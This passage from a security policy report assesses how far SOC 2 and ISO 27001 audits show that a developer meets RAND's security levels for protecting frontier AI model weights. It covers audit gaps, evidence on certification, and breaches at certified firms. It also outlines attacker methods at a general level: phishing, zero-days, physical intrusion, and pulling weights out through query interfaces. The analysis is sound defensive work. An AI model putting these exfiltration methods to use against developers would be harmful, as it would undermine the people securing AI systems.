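RAND matched its measures to the categories of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework but not to SOC 2 or ISO 27001, so the matches in the next table are judgements based on the standards' wording. A *close* counterpart is a SOC 2 criterion or an ISO 27001 requirement or control that covers the same safeguard. A *general* counterpart covers the subject so broadly that a much weaker safeguard would also satisfy it. SOC 2's points of focus count only as general, because companies do not have to meet them.

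The table includes the main measures at each level. Each level also requires everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Close counterpart | General counterpart only | No counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Access limited to people who need it; a log of access to the weights; firewalls and antivirus software; security training for new staff; yearly internal reviews; basic incident response | Encrypted weights; a second proof of identity at login; software updates within two weeks, or a month in difficult cases | None of the main measures |
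| SL2 | Guarded data centres with visitor logs; security reviews of suppliers; monitoring of configurations; secure software development | Weights kept on servers and never on laptops; hardware security keys for sensitive access; control of stray copies; updates within 7 days on personal devices and 21 in production; a penetration test by an accredited outside firm | Fake phishing attacks on staff; a bug bounty; training the model to withstand hostile inputs |
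| SL3 | Automated detection of anomalies; a risk register; an inventory of software | Two-person approval of changes to sensitive code; weights in a few central locations; an insider threat programme, with extensive screening every six months; critical updates within 2 days on personal devices and 7 in production | Interfaces that resist copying of the weights; an elite red team with employee credentials and access to the code; decoy copies of the weights; two independent security layers |
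| SL4 | Complete records of who enters protected areas | Weights separated from other systems; limits on outgoing data, enforced by hardware; monitoring logs that nobody can edit; a list of approved software | Confidential computing; deliberate attempts to exfiltrate the weights; specialised hardware at every outside connection; vetting of investors; four independent security layers |
| SL5 | None of the main measures | Armed guards, and no access without a second trusted person; very strict limits on suppliers | Complete network isolation; hardware modules that run the model and cannot release its weights; formal proof that key hardware is correct; bodyguards or similar protection for key staff; eight independent security layers |

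The middle column shows why a SOC 2 report and a RAND benchmark can seem to cover the same security measures. Software updates appear at SL1, SL2 and SL3, with a shorter deadline at each level, but under SOC 2 and ISO 27001 the company sets its own deadline. A company that always updates its production systems within its own 30-day limit can get a clean result from its auditors, even though that limit is nine days longer than SL2 allows.

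For SL3, RAND suggests that at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights through a restricted connection, at most 50 should have direct access on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to make copies. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 call for limiting access to people who need it, but a company could meet that standard while giving access to 300 researchers, if each had a documented need.

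Someone with the full SOC 2 Type 2 report may be able to place audited controls on RAND's scale. If the report gives a seven-day deadline and the auditor found that the company met it, that is good evidence that the company has one SL3 measure in place. An ISO 27001 certificate or the SOC 2 auditor's opinion alone would not include the deadline.

### What the audits leave out

The measures in the last column of the table are mostly ones that assume an attacker has already got past the ordinary controls.

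**Copy-resistant interfaces.** At SL3, even an authorised researcher should not be able to read the weights directly, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. RAND suggests three ways to prevent direct reading.

In one approach, researchers use only functions that the security team has reviewed, such as one that takes text and returns the model's answer. The review has to consider misuse, because a thief could collect all the weights by repeatedly calling a function that returns just one weight by its position.

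In the second, researchers can run any code on a secure server, but very little data can leave it. RAND gives the example of 400 kilobytes an hour, at which a two-terabyte model would take about 570 years to copy out. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its stored size, since a thief might use a compressed or partial copy. Copying out that tenth would still take about 57 years. A company could satisfy ISO 27001's control on data leakage with this limit or a far looser one of a megabyte per second.

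In the third, researchers have free access to the weights on computers with no outside connection, in a room where nobody can bring in or take out electronic storage. RAND notes that many existing workflows satisfy none of the three because they give researchers full access to the weights. These include workflows that use popular software for debugging models and studying how they work.

Encryption normally protects files while they are stored or transmitted, but a computer has to decrypt a model's weights to run it, so whoever controls the computer can read them. Confidential computing moves this work into a protected part of the processor, which holds the key, runs only pre-approved code, and releases only the model's answers. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that developers should adopt it. In mid-2024, however, RAND considered the technology unready for production, and the versions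 available for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks. A company can satisfy ISO 27001's control on encryption and key management by encrypting only stored and transmitted data.

SL4 requires a developer to keep testing whether its model weights can be stolen. Software inside the protected environment repeatedly tries to copy itself and contact a server on the internet. Human testers also start on the machine that stores the weights and look for a way to get data out.

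An auditor who compares the network's settings with its documented design may miss leaks through unintended connections, since these presumably aren't in the design. One expert told RAND that unintended communications occurred about 300 times a year on classified networks that are meant to be cut off from the internet.

A company can meet ISO 27001's control on separating networks by dividing its office network into zones. At SL4, the weights must be on physically separate equipment with a few defined connections to the outside. At SL5, training and most research would take place on a network with no ordinary outside connections, and no more than 50 gigabytes a month could leave it by any route.

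RAND calls two security layers independent if each should hold even when an attacker has completely defeated the other. Reviewers therefore test each layer separately and treat the failure of one as a failure of the whole system. A SOC 2 auditor can instead accept a failed control because another made up for it. That is reasonable for judging whether a company kept its commitments, but it allows a company to get a clean opinion while relying on its last working defence.

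### Three attacks against audited controls

How much these omissions matter depends on the attacker, as three of the attack techniques RAND describes show. The percentages are RAND's estimated chances of success against a company at SL1.

| Technique | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining a login by deceiving staff | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Finding and using a software flaw unknown to the vendor | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
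| Getting direct physical access to a sensitive system | Up to 20% | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% |

Audited controls help most against stolen logins. An auditor can check that employees need a second proof of identity, that they have access only to what their work requires, and that they lose it when they leave. These controls can stop an OC2 attacker, but the kind of second proof matters. SL1 allows codes sent by text message. RAND cites a criminal service, reportedly sold for $400 a month, that can get past such checks. SL2 requires hardware security keys, which resist phishing, but a company could pass a SOC 2 examination with either method.

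An OC3 attacker may take over a computer where the employee has already logged in, or obtain the password at home. In the breach of LastPass, a password manager, attackers exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix became available. They then recorded the employee typing the password. An audit would probably not have covered that computer. SL3's copy-resistant interfaces would still help, because they limit what a thief can take even with a valid login.

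States may be able to forge a login instead of stealing one. The attackers behind the SolarWinds breach, who got into many organisations through a common software supplier, created false login tokens for Microsoft's cloud. A forged login might look like an authorised user's in the access records an auditor samples.

A *zero-day* is a software flaw that the vendor has not yet discovered. According to RAND, buyers can find them for between $10,000 and $2.5 million each. At those prices, an OC2 attacker could afford the cheapest and an OC3 operation with a million dollars might buy several, while leading states find their own.

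Vulnerability scans look for known flaws, so they don't detect zero-days, and a deadline for installing updates starts only once the vendor has released a fix. That can take years. An earlier RAND study found a median of five years between an exploit developer's discovery of a flaw and its detection by an outsider.

Other audited controls can still limit the damage. A flaw in a web server is less useful to an attacker if that server has no permission to read the weights, and monitoring may detect what the attacker does next. These controls may be enough against one or two flaws. RAND warns that software-based monitoring and a modest number of defensive layers can fail against an attacker with 50 zero-days, since the monitoring software has flaws too. It scored OC3 attackers 2 for access to that many zero-days, OC4 attackers 4 and OC5 attackers 5. The higher security levels therefore require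 more independent layers and put critical safeguards into hardware.

Thieves posing as overnight cleaners got into the London offices of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank and installed devices that recorded what staff typed, as part of an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 both cover entry to buildings, but an auditor who checked the visitor log might have found nothing wrong with the thieves' entries.

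Good locks and visitor logs are about enough for SL2, and RAND considers the SL2 data-centre requirement met if the weights are stored with a standard cloud provider. SL3 adds hourly sweeps for intruders, monthly sweeps for unauthorised devices, and testers who try to get into the building. The monthly sweep might have found the devices at the bank. At SL4, nobody may take a phone, laptop or USB stick near the weights, and even two people together need further approval to access them.

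If the developer carved out its cloud supplier, its own auditor may have tested none of this.

### Why strength in one category does not cover for another

RAND treats categories of attack as independent paths to the weights, so closing one path leaves the others open. In a made-up example, an attacker has three such paths, with chances of success of 60, 30 and 30 per cent. If the attacker tries all three, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7), or about 80 per cent. If the developer closes the first path completely, the chance is still 1 − (0.7 × 0.7), or 51 per cent. An attacker who can make only one attempt would switch to another path and have a 30 per cent chance of success.

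The number of controls an auditor found to be working is a poor guide to how well model weights are protected. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 cover logins, software changes and suppliers in detail, but recruitment by a hostile party much less. A company can satisfy an auditor on staff security with background checks, confidentiality agreements and a way to report security events. These measures have some value. In a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking information, colleagues or others had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases. But a background check at hiring does little to identify someone who will accept a bribe three years later. RAND's SL3 list combines repeated screening with interfaces that would stop a bribed employee from taking the weights.

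An extra copy of the weights can undermine strong security in the same way. If a developer guards its main copy to SL4 but a researcher leaves another on an ordinary server, a thief only needs to break into that server.

### Which standards RAND does name

None of RAND's five benchmarks mentions SOC 2 or ISO 27001, although each refers to at least one other outside standard.

| Level | Outside standards that RAND names |
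|---|---|
| SL1 | "Traditional" stage of the Zero Trust Maturity Model |
| SL2 | "Initial" stage of the same model; NIST's Secure Software Development Framework |
| SL3 | "Advanced" stage; NIST SP 800-171 or equivalent; Level 3 of CMMC 2.0, once final |
| SL4 | "Optimal" stage; FedRAMP High; SLSA Level 3 |
| SL5 | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information; FIPS 140-3 for some hardware |

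The Zero Trust Maturity Model, from the US government's cybersecurity agency CISA, describes how far an organisation has moved towards checking every request instead of trusting whatever is already on its network. NIST SP 800-171 and CMMC apply to contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information. FedRAMP High is the strictest tier of a US programme for cloud services, SLSA covers how suppliers build software, and FIPS 140-3 covers devices that protect cryptographic keys. Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information is among the most closely guarded material the US government holds.

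RAND uses these standards as lists of safeguards and does not require developers to be certified against them. A developer at SL4 needs controls "commensurate with" FedRAMP High but not necessarily a FedRAMP certification, and one at SL5 does not need government accreditation. Each standard is also only one item in RAND's benchmark, so a cloud service could have FedRAMP High authorisation and still lack confidential computing, four independent layers of security and most of the other SL4 measures.

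The benchmarks come closest to requiring a general audit at SL2, where an accredited outside organisation must review the system and carry out a penetration test before the developer considers it secure. A SOC 2 or ISO 27001 audit could be part of that review, but it would not replace the penetration test, which neither framework requires.

### Controls that no standard defines

Some of the most important measures have no established standard, so even a willing auditor would have little to measure them against.

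- **Limits on outgoing data.** RAND suggests that no more than about 5 per cent of the size of the weights should leave an SL4 environment each year, but says that finding the right threshold needs more research.
- **Copy-resistant interfaces.** RAND offers designs and leaves each security team to decide which are strong enough.
- **Hardware modules for AI.** SL5 relies on devices that would let staff run or adjust a model without ever releasing its weights. In 2024, RAND did not know of any that existed.
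- **Software components.** SLSA Level 3 does not cover the other programs that a piece of software depends on, and RAND says that nobody formally verifies compliance with SLSA.
- **Defences inside the model.** RAND includes measures such as detecting hostile inputs but considers them less reliable than most of the others, because the field is so new.

An auditor could confirm that a developer keeps outgoing data within the limit it chose. Without a standard, the auditor would have no agreed basis for saying that the limit was too high. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues has since proposed controls for the top of the security-level scale, but it is a first draft.

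*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) considers who might set and enforce such standards. It examines seven American compliance regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and outlines four approaches for AI. The government-enforced approach would draw on NIST standards "if developed" and include in-person government inspections and penetration tests. The paper rates the security this approach could achieve as high, with measures capable of defending against states.

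The industry-led option that Mitch and colleagues describe is closer to SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Developers would join voluntarily, and outside assessors would periodically audit them against requirements the industry had helped write. The researchers rated the option's security as medium-low, partly because strict requirements might discourage companies from joining. Their ratings are their own and describe the likely effect on the whole industry, so a particular company could do much better. The ratings are also for schemes with requirements written for AI developers, which SOC 2 and ISO 27001 lack.

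### Where the experts disagree

The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 on RAND's scale. At SL3 they differed over details, with some wanting slightly more security and others slightly less. They disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

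Several of the measures that SOC 2 and ISO 27001 lack were among the most disputed:

- Some experts said that weights could not be secure unless a developer cut the number of people with access drastically, perhaps to the low tens. Others called this unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.
- Some considered limits on outgoing data extremely useful and easy to live with. Others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.
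- Many thought decoy copies of the weights ineffective.

If a developer lacks one disputed measure, that is therefore weak evidence that it falls short of SL3 or SL4, but the evidence is much stronger if it lacks nearly all of them, since the experts would have to be wrong about many measures at once.

The experts' views varied little on digital attacks but widely on physical intrusion, supply chains and human intelligence. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are strongest on digital attacks, where experts know most about what attackers can do.

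Many experts independently stressed the importance of modern, well-run security foundations that let a team control and monitor its systems, add other safeguards and respond to incidents. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits cover much of this, which counts in the credentials' favour. A developer without a reliable record of its users, machines and software changes would find it hard to limit access to its weights to 50 people, or to know whether it had.

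### What level a certified developer can be presumed to reach

A developer with a clean SOC 2 Type 2 opinion and an ISO 27001 certificate, both covering the systems that hold its weights, has probably reached SL1 and put many of the SL2 measures in place. This is a judgement, because RAND did not assess either credential against its security levels.

A company with both credentials can only be presumed to reach SL1, since neither credential strictly requires every SL1 measure. An auditor might accept weaker logins or slower updates than RAND recommends. But the SL1 measures are common business practice, and a company that lacked several of them would probably struggle to convince two sets of auditors that its controls were suitable.

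It is more reasonable to presume that a frontier developer meets SL2 than that certified companies in general do. RAND's 2026 report on research secrets says that the measures at lower levels align closely with best practices that most frontier developers "might already be implementing". But this is a cautious remark about the industry, and it would apply equally to a developer with no credentials.

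A reviewer could settle the matter for a particular developer by asking for evidence of the SL2 measures that the audits cover loosely or not at all:

1. Do staff need a hardware security key each time they reach the weights?
2. Does the developer prevent or search for stray copies?
3. Has an accredited outside firm carried out a penetration test, and what did it find?
4. Does the developer install security updates within 7 days on personal devices and 21 days on production systems?
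5. Is a qualified team on call at all hours?

If the SOC 2 report lists these as controls and the auditor's tests found no exceptions, the report provides much of the evidence needed to claim that the weights are safe from most professional opportunists. That evidence would not support the same claim about employees, because SL2 does not cover insider threats, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

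Holding both SOC 2 and ISO 27001 is not a good reason to presume that a developer has reached SL3. A certified developer may well have reached it, but the evidence would have to come from its specific measures, such as copy-resistant interfaces, independent layers of security, and tests by a skilled red team with inside access.

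## Do certified organisations resist attackers better?

If SOC 2 and ISO 27001 make organisations harder to attack, certified organisations should suffer fewer breaches than similar uncertified ones. Hardly anyone has tested this directly. Mitch and colleagues compared American compliance regimes for RAND in 2025 and found too little public data on the security of the organisations covered to say which approach worked best. Most of the evidence concerns related questions, such as how investors react to certificates, how often certified firms make insurance claims, and whether particular controls prevent incidents.

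### What researchers have measured about ISO 27001

Most empirical studies of ISO 27001 look at why companies adopt it, and a few look at how the stock market responds. *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* (Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen, 2026) reviewed this research and found mixed results. Two studies, of 32 and 25 companies, found no gain in share price from certification, while another, of 111 announcements, found a gain. *The stock market impact of information security* (Malliouris and Simpson, 2019) found that share prices fell relative to expectations when companies became compliant.

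Even a consistent investor reaction to certification would be weak evidence about theft. Investors may expect fewer breaches, but they may also dislike the cost, and they can't see the systems any better than other outsiders.

A 2022 study by Toftegaard came closer to measuring security itself. It found that ISO 27001 certification had mixed effects on the technical security of Norwegian electricity grid operators, according to *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* by Gandal, Moore and colleagues.

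Özmen and colleagues note that a certificate may cover a single office or a whole corporation. A study that counts both cases as certified will group organisations that changed a great deal with others that changed very little, and may underestimate what a thorough certification achieves.

### The insurance figures for Cyber Essentials

The most striking figure on outcomes is for another scheme, Cyber Essentials, through which the UK government promotes five basic technical controls. In a 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cybersecurity minister said that certified organisations were 92 per cent less likely to make an insurance claim, and presented this as proof that the scheme works.

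According to *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) by CyberSmart, a vendor in this market, an earlier version of the figure, 80 per cent, came from comparing certified organisations with uncertified ones that had the same insurance policy. This makes the comparison somewhat better than it first sounds, because it rules out different cover as an explanation for the gap.

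It doesn't make the two groups alike, though. CyberSmart also says that many certification providers include insurance with the certificate, often free. Some certified firms may have cover they never sought, while a firm that buys the same policy separately may do so because it expects trouble.

Certified firms are also a small minority. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reported that just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate in February 2024, out of more than 5 million that could have had one. The UK government counted 38,591 basic certificates in the year to June 2025, under 1 per cent of 5 million. The firms that apply are probably more careful about security than the rest, and would probably have made fewer claims even without a certificate.

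A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that the certificate does nothing, and that careful firms make one claim a year per 100 firms while careless firms make eight. If 95 per cent of certified firms are careful but only 10 per cent of the others are, certified firms will make 1.35 claims a year per 100 firms and the others will make 7.3.

- Certified firms make 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 8 = 1.35 claims per 100.
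- Uncertified firms make 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 8 = 7.3 claims per 100.

Under these assumptions, certified firms make about 82 per cent fewer claims even though the certificate has no effect. The assumptions are extreme, and the controls probably account for some of the real difference, but the insurance figure alone can't be used to determine how much.

*Cyber Essentials FAQs*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a large wealth management company that asked all of its more than 2,800 partner firms to get Cyber Essentials Plus, the version that includes hands-on technical tests. Security incidents then fell by around 80 per cent. Because the company asked every partner, this case partly avoids the problem that careful firms are more likely to seek certification. However, incidents may have fallen for other reasons over the same period, and only figures for similar firms outside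 the network could rule that out.

The UK government also commissioned an independent evaluation, Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024). According to the summary on the government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* page, it found that the scheme protects organisations of all sizes, including larger ones that use other standards. If so, organisations with broader credentials may still have gaps in basic security.

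None of this evidence concerns determined attackers. The government designed Cyber Essentials against the most common attacks on the internet, mostly OC1 and OC2 in RAND's terms. Insurance claims are also a poor measure of theft by copying, because a firm will notice when criminals lock its computers but may never learn that someone has copied a file.

### When the reason for the difference doesn't matter

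Someone deciding whether to require certification needs to know whether it improves security. If certified firms are more secure only because careful firms are more likely to apply, forcing careless firms to apply might change little.

A certificate could help someone judge a developer's security even if certification did not improve it, provided that careful firms were much more likely to hold one. In the made-up example, choosing a certified supplier would reduce the risk by about 82 per cent, although the certificate did not make any supplier safer.

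SOC 2 and ISO 27001 can signal good security only as long as careless firms don't obtain them. Özmen and colleagues cite estimates that ISO 27001 certification typically takes 6 to 18 months and can cost more than €50,000. The time and expense may discourage a small company but are trivial for a frontier AI developer. Developers that sell to businesses also have a strong commercial reason to obtain both credentials, because customers ask for them. If a careless developer is nearly as likely as a careful one to hold both, the credentials do little to distinguish them.

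The Cyber Essentials figure doesn't apply to AI developers. It compares the organisations that chose to certify, under 1 per cent of the total, with the rest. A comparison of frontier developers would cover only a handful of companies, most of which probably hold the same credentials.

### Do the controls themselves prevent incidents?

Gandal and colleagues studied controls instead of certificates, using a government survey of Israeli firms with more than ten employees that ran from July 2020 to March 2021. The law required all 2,500 firms that received it to respond, and 2,020 did. The survey listed 20 security controls and included a question about whether the firm had dealt with a cyberattack in the past 12 months.

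Initial results showed that firms with more controls reported more incidents, probably because firms buy security after an attack and because attackers prefer large, wealthy firms, which also spend more on security. Research on American hospitals has had the same problem. Gandal and colleagues cite one study that linked higher security investment to more breaches, and another that found that hospitals that invested before a breach were less likely to suffer a later one.

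To get round the problem, the study used an *instrumental variable*, a factor that affects a firm's incidents only through the number of controls it has. Israel's National Cyber Directorate issued security guidance in June 2017, and 384 of the 993 firms that knew about it said they had implemented it fully. Because the guidance came out well before the survey period, those firms had probably adopted more controls before the attacks in question.

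The averages show roughly how the method works. Firms that had fully implemented the guidance had 15.8 controls on average and the others had 14.7. Among the first group 42 per cent had handled an incident, against 49 per cent of the second. Dividing the 7-point difference in incidents by the 1.1 extra controls suggests that each control reduces the chance of an incident by about 6 percentage points. The full analysis also adjusts for size, industry and use of the internet, and gives these estimates for the firms at highest risk:

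| Type of firm | Change in controls | Estimated chance of an incident in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Large, high revenue, using cloud services and e-commerce | Adopting all six basic controls | Falls from 80% to 42% |
| Large, high revenue, using cloud services | 18 of the 20 controls instead of 13 | Falls from 81% to 58% |

The six basic controls are strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, software its maker still supports, and encryption. The study indirectly supports SOC 2 and ISO 27001, because their auditors check for most of these controls, and such controls seem to reduce incidents.

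The estimate may be too high. Gandal and colleagues interpret full implementation as a sign that a firm was vigilant. A vigilant firm may also choose its suppliers more carefully or have staff who report suspicious messages sooner, and the estimate would include those benefits as effects of the listed controls. But firms with better monitoring may also notice more attacks, which would make their controls look less useful.

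The survey counted attempted attacks as well as successful ones. Only about 10 per cent of the firms that had handled an incident reported any harm from it, too few for the researchers to study harm separately. The fall from 80 to 42 per cent is therefore in incidents a security team had to deal with, and the effect on successful thefts could be larger or smaller. Even with all six basic controls, two in five of the riskiest firms had an incident in a year, and a frontier developer is a more attractive target than most of those firms.

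### What full compliance can leave open

Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020), in *Compliance Cautions*, examined what could still go wrong at an organisation that followed a standard perfectly. They studied three American standards: the tax authority's rules for protecting tax data, the payment card industry's data security standard (PCI DSS), and a standard for computer systems in the electric grid. At least three researchers read each standard line by line, and they kept only the 148 problems on which they all agreed.

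Four compliance experts then assessed 49 of these, a selection weighted towards the most serious. They confirmed 36 from their own experience, thought 10 were plausible elsewhere and rejected 3. All four had also seen auditors use a standard as a line-by-line checklist, though it may never have been meant to be used that way.

Several of the problems would matter for model weights too:

- PCI DSS protected only the part of the network that held card data. A company with no security elsewhere could pass, and an attacker could then start from the unprotected part.
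- The tax rules required an inventory of devices but no comparison with the devices that ought to be there. An intruder's machine could end up on the official list. An unchecked inventory of weight copies would have the same weakness.
- The tax rules called for a review after any "significant change" without defining one. ISO 27001's duty to repeat the risk assessment depends on the same vague term.
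- The tax rules made people change their passwords regularly, which encourages them to write the new ones down. Here the standard may have made security worse.

SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are less detailed than the three standards Stevens and colleagues studied, so they probably contain fewer outdated instructions.

The study also assumed that organisations did exactly what the standard required, which is often untrue. New York City's cyber defence agency, which provided two of the experts, had extra safeguards that removed some of the problems. For example, software alerted its security team whenever a new device joined the network. The experts also thought that many of the problems in the tax rules were less likely to occur than the researchers did.

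Many organisations also do their compliance work shortly before an audit and neglect it afterwards, according to earlier research that Stevens and colleagues cite. The New York team spent about four months preparing for one inspection. A Type 2 SOC 2 examination reduces this problem, but an organisation with an ISO 27001 certificate could put off some of the work until the next annual audit.

### Independent audits and self-attestation

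The evidence for audits is stronger when they are compared with companies' own claims of compliance. Mitch and colleagues describe how the US Defense Department at first let contractors attest to their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. In 2019 the department's inspector general audited a sample of them and found that they had not consistently implemented the required controls. The failings included missing multifactor authentication, poor handling of known vulnerabilities and weak protection of sensitive information. The department now requires many contractors to have an independent assessment before they can win contracts.

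In American health care, the government similarly relied mainly on organisations' self-assessments and formally audited them only after complaints or breaches. When it began auditing a sample without waiting for either, it found widespread failures to comply, and many organisations lacked basic protections for electronic health records.

Both cases suggest that a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate is better evidence than a developer's statement that it follows the same practices, though neither shows how much an audit misses.

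### A test of the certifiers

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested certifiers directly. Online shops that take card payments must regularly pass a scan of their website, which earns them a certificate. The researchers built a working online shop with 35 deliberate security flaws. A scanner could detect 29 of these from outside, and industry rules required the shop to fix 26 of the 29.

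The researchers then ordered scans from six companies, as an ordinary shop would. After each scan they fixed only what the company required, and repeated the process until it issued a certificate.

| Scanner | Price | Approved by the card industry's council | Flaws found, of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,995 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
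| 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |
| 4 | $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |

All six scanners certified the shop while it still had major flaws. None detected that it sent sensitive information over an unencrypted connection. All six detected that anyone on the internet could connect to the shop's database, but only two required a fix, although the industry's guidance treats this as an automatic failure. The most expensive scanner left more flaws in place than one costing a twelfth as much. Scanners 1 and 4 gave identical results because they use the same technology.

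Rahaman and colleagues also checked 1,203 real shopping sites with a less intrusive tool they had built, and found that 86 per cent had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification. They could not confirm that each site was certified, but assumed that most were because banks require it.

The researchers tested automated scans, not the on-site audits that large merchants undergo. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 auditors interview people and read records, so they may do better or worse. The experiment does show that approval by an industry body does not guarantee a thorough check, and that customers can get the same certificate from checkers of very different quality. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on SOC 2 auditors, for example by having several firms audit the same company with known faults.

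### Who pays the auditor

A company that wants a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate chooses and pays its auditor, while the customers who will rely on the result usually do neither. This gives the auditor a reason to please the company, which mostly wants a clean report quickly and cheaply. A strict auditor may lose the client to a more lenient one, and a fixed fee doesn't cover the time that extra testing takes.

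Customers have little basis for demanding better audits. Many see only a badge on a website, which looks the same whether the auditor spent a week or a month. If customers can't recognise a better audit, they won't insist on one, and a company has little reason to pay for it.

Several pressures discourage auditors from favouring their clients. Accountants can lose their licences, courts can hold them liable, and their opinions are worth little if nobody trusts them. ISO 27001 certifiers answer to their accreditation bodies. These pressures probably work best against outright fraud. They are weaker where an auditor must use judgement, such as deciding whether a system boundary is too narrow or whether three days is too long to remove a former employee's access. These decisions matter a great deal for the security of weights, and an auditor can make them in the client's favour without breaking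 any rule.

A developer could make its audit more credible by letting someone else choose the auditor, such as a regulator or a group of major customers. It could also publish how many hours the auditor spent on the systems that hold the weights.

### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver, accused Delve, a start-up that sells software to help companies pass audits, of producing fake evidence, writing the auditors' conclusions for them and skipping major requirements, while telling clients that they had complied in full (*Delve*, 2026). According to DeepDelver, the audit firms merely approved the results. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) said the accusations covered both SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and warned that companies that had relied on such reports might bear the legal risk.

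Delve disputes the allegations. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the company attributed the similarity between its clients' reports to standard industry templates. Infinity Compliance reported that Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the allegations "falsified" and "AI-generated".

The accusations remain unproven. IANS presented its analysis as conditional on their accuracy, and Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, found them specific enough to take seriously but had not verified them. Reports also conflict on who Delve's clients were. Inc. named the AI start-up Lovable among the clients moving to a competitor, but Infinity Compliance reported that Lovable denied being a client.

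Templates plausibly explain some of the similarity. Many small companies rent the same cloud services and use the same office software, so their controls and the descriptions of them will often look alike. Identical test results would be harder to explain, because results should depend on what the auditor found at each company.

Even if Delve is cleared, a reviewer assessing a claim about model weights should find out which firm signed the report, whether that firm holds a licence or accreditation, and whether the tests in the report are specific to this developer's systems. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, also points out that a report can differ from what is happening inside a supplier. Chio runs a company in this field, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

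### When attackers break into certified companies

The retailer Target is the standard example of a certified company that attackers broke into. Stevens and colleagues report that auditors certified Target as compliant with PCI DSS, the payment card security standard, in September 2013, and that it suffered a data breach that November. Rahaman and colleagues put the loss at 40 million payment cards and attribute it to insecure practices inside Target's own network.

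Microsoft is a closer comparison for AI developers, because it runs very large cloud services and must defend against state hackers. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins and read the e-mail of senior American officials. Microsoft's cloud services had SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates at the time. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major incidents, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. The board also found that Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys in 2021, and that the State Department, a Microsoft customer, had discovered the intrusion first.

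Such cases show that certified companies are not safe from serious attacks. They don't show that certification is useless, because nearly all large cloud providers are certified, so most victims could be certified even if certification helped. Suppose that 95 of 100 large providers are certified, and that each year a certified provider has a 4 per cent chance of a serious intrusion and an uncertified one has a 20 per cent chance. On average, 3.8 certified providers and one uncertified provider would suffer an intrusion each year. About four in five victims would be certified, even though an uncertified provider would be five times as likely to suffer an intrusion.

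The same mistake can make certificates look more effective than they are. PECB's *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014-2015* promotes certification, which PECB sells, on the grounds that none of the victims was certified. By its own figures, only 22,349 companies worldwide held an ISO 27001 certificate in 2013. If 5 per cent of the companies large enough for such a list were certified, and certification had no effect, a list of ten breaches would contain no certified company about 60 per cent of the time.

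An individual case is more useful when investigators publish what went wrong, because readers can then check whether the failed control was within the audited scope, whether the auditor tested it, and whether the standard required it. The stolen Microsoft key is a good example because, like a set of weights, it was a small number of files that stayed useful to whoever copied them. Microsoft did not notice the theft. An audit that confirmed Microsoft had a key management policy would have missed the problem unless the auditor had also asked when Microsoft last replaced this key.

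## How much should a certificate raise confidence in a weight-security claim?

Suppose an AI developer argues that a crime syndicate would probably fail to steal its weights because the developer holds a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate. The syndicate could succeed even if both credentials were genuine, so the argument is missing premises. Engineers who assess nuclear plants and aircraft have long dealt with arguments like this, and they have methods for finding missing premises and judging how much a piece of evidence should count.

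Their main tool is the *assurance case*, which extends the safety case to security and other critical properties. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates structured cases to the 1970s. Security cases are newer, and *Security Assurance Cases* (2020) was, as far as its authors knew, the first systematic review of research on them.

### The argument with its missing premises

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes evidence as usually supporting a claim in two steps. The first establishes "something measured", such as the result of a particular test. The second is an argument connecting that measurement to "something useful", such as the absence of a certain kind of failure. Bloomfield and Rushby write that if the measured facts only suggest the useful claim, either the reasoning is fallacious or some premises are missing.

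For SOC 2 and ISO 27001, the useful claim is that an outside attacker in RAND's OC3 class (ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million) would probably fail to steal the weights. The argument for that claim, with its missing premises written out, is as follows.

1. *Evidence.* The developer holds an unqualified SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate.
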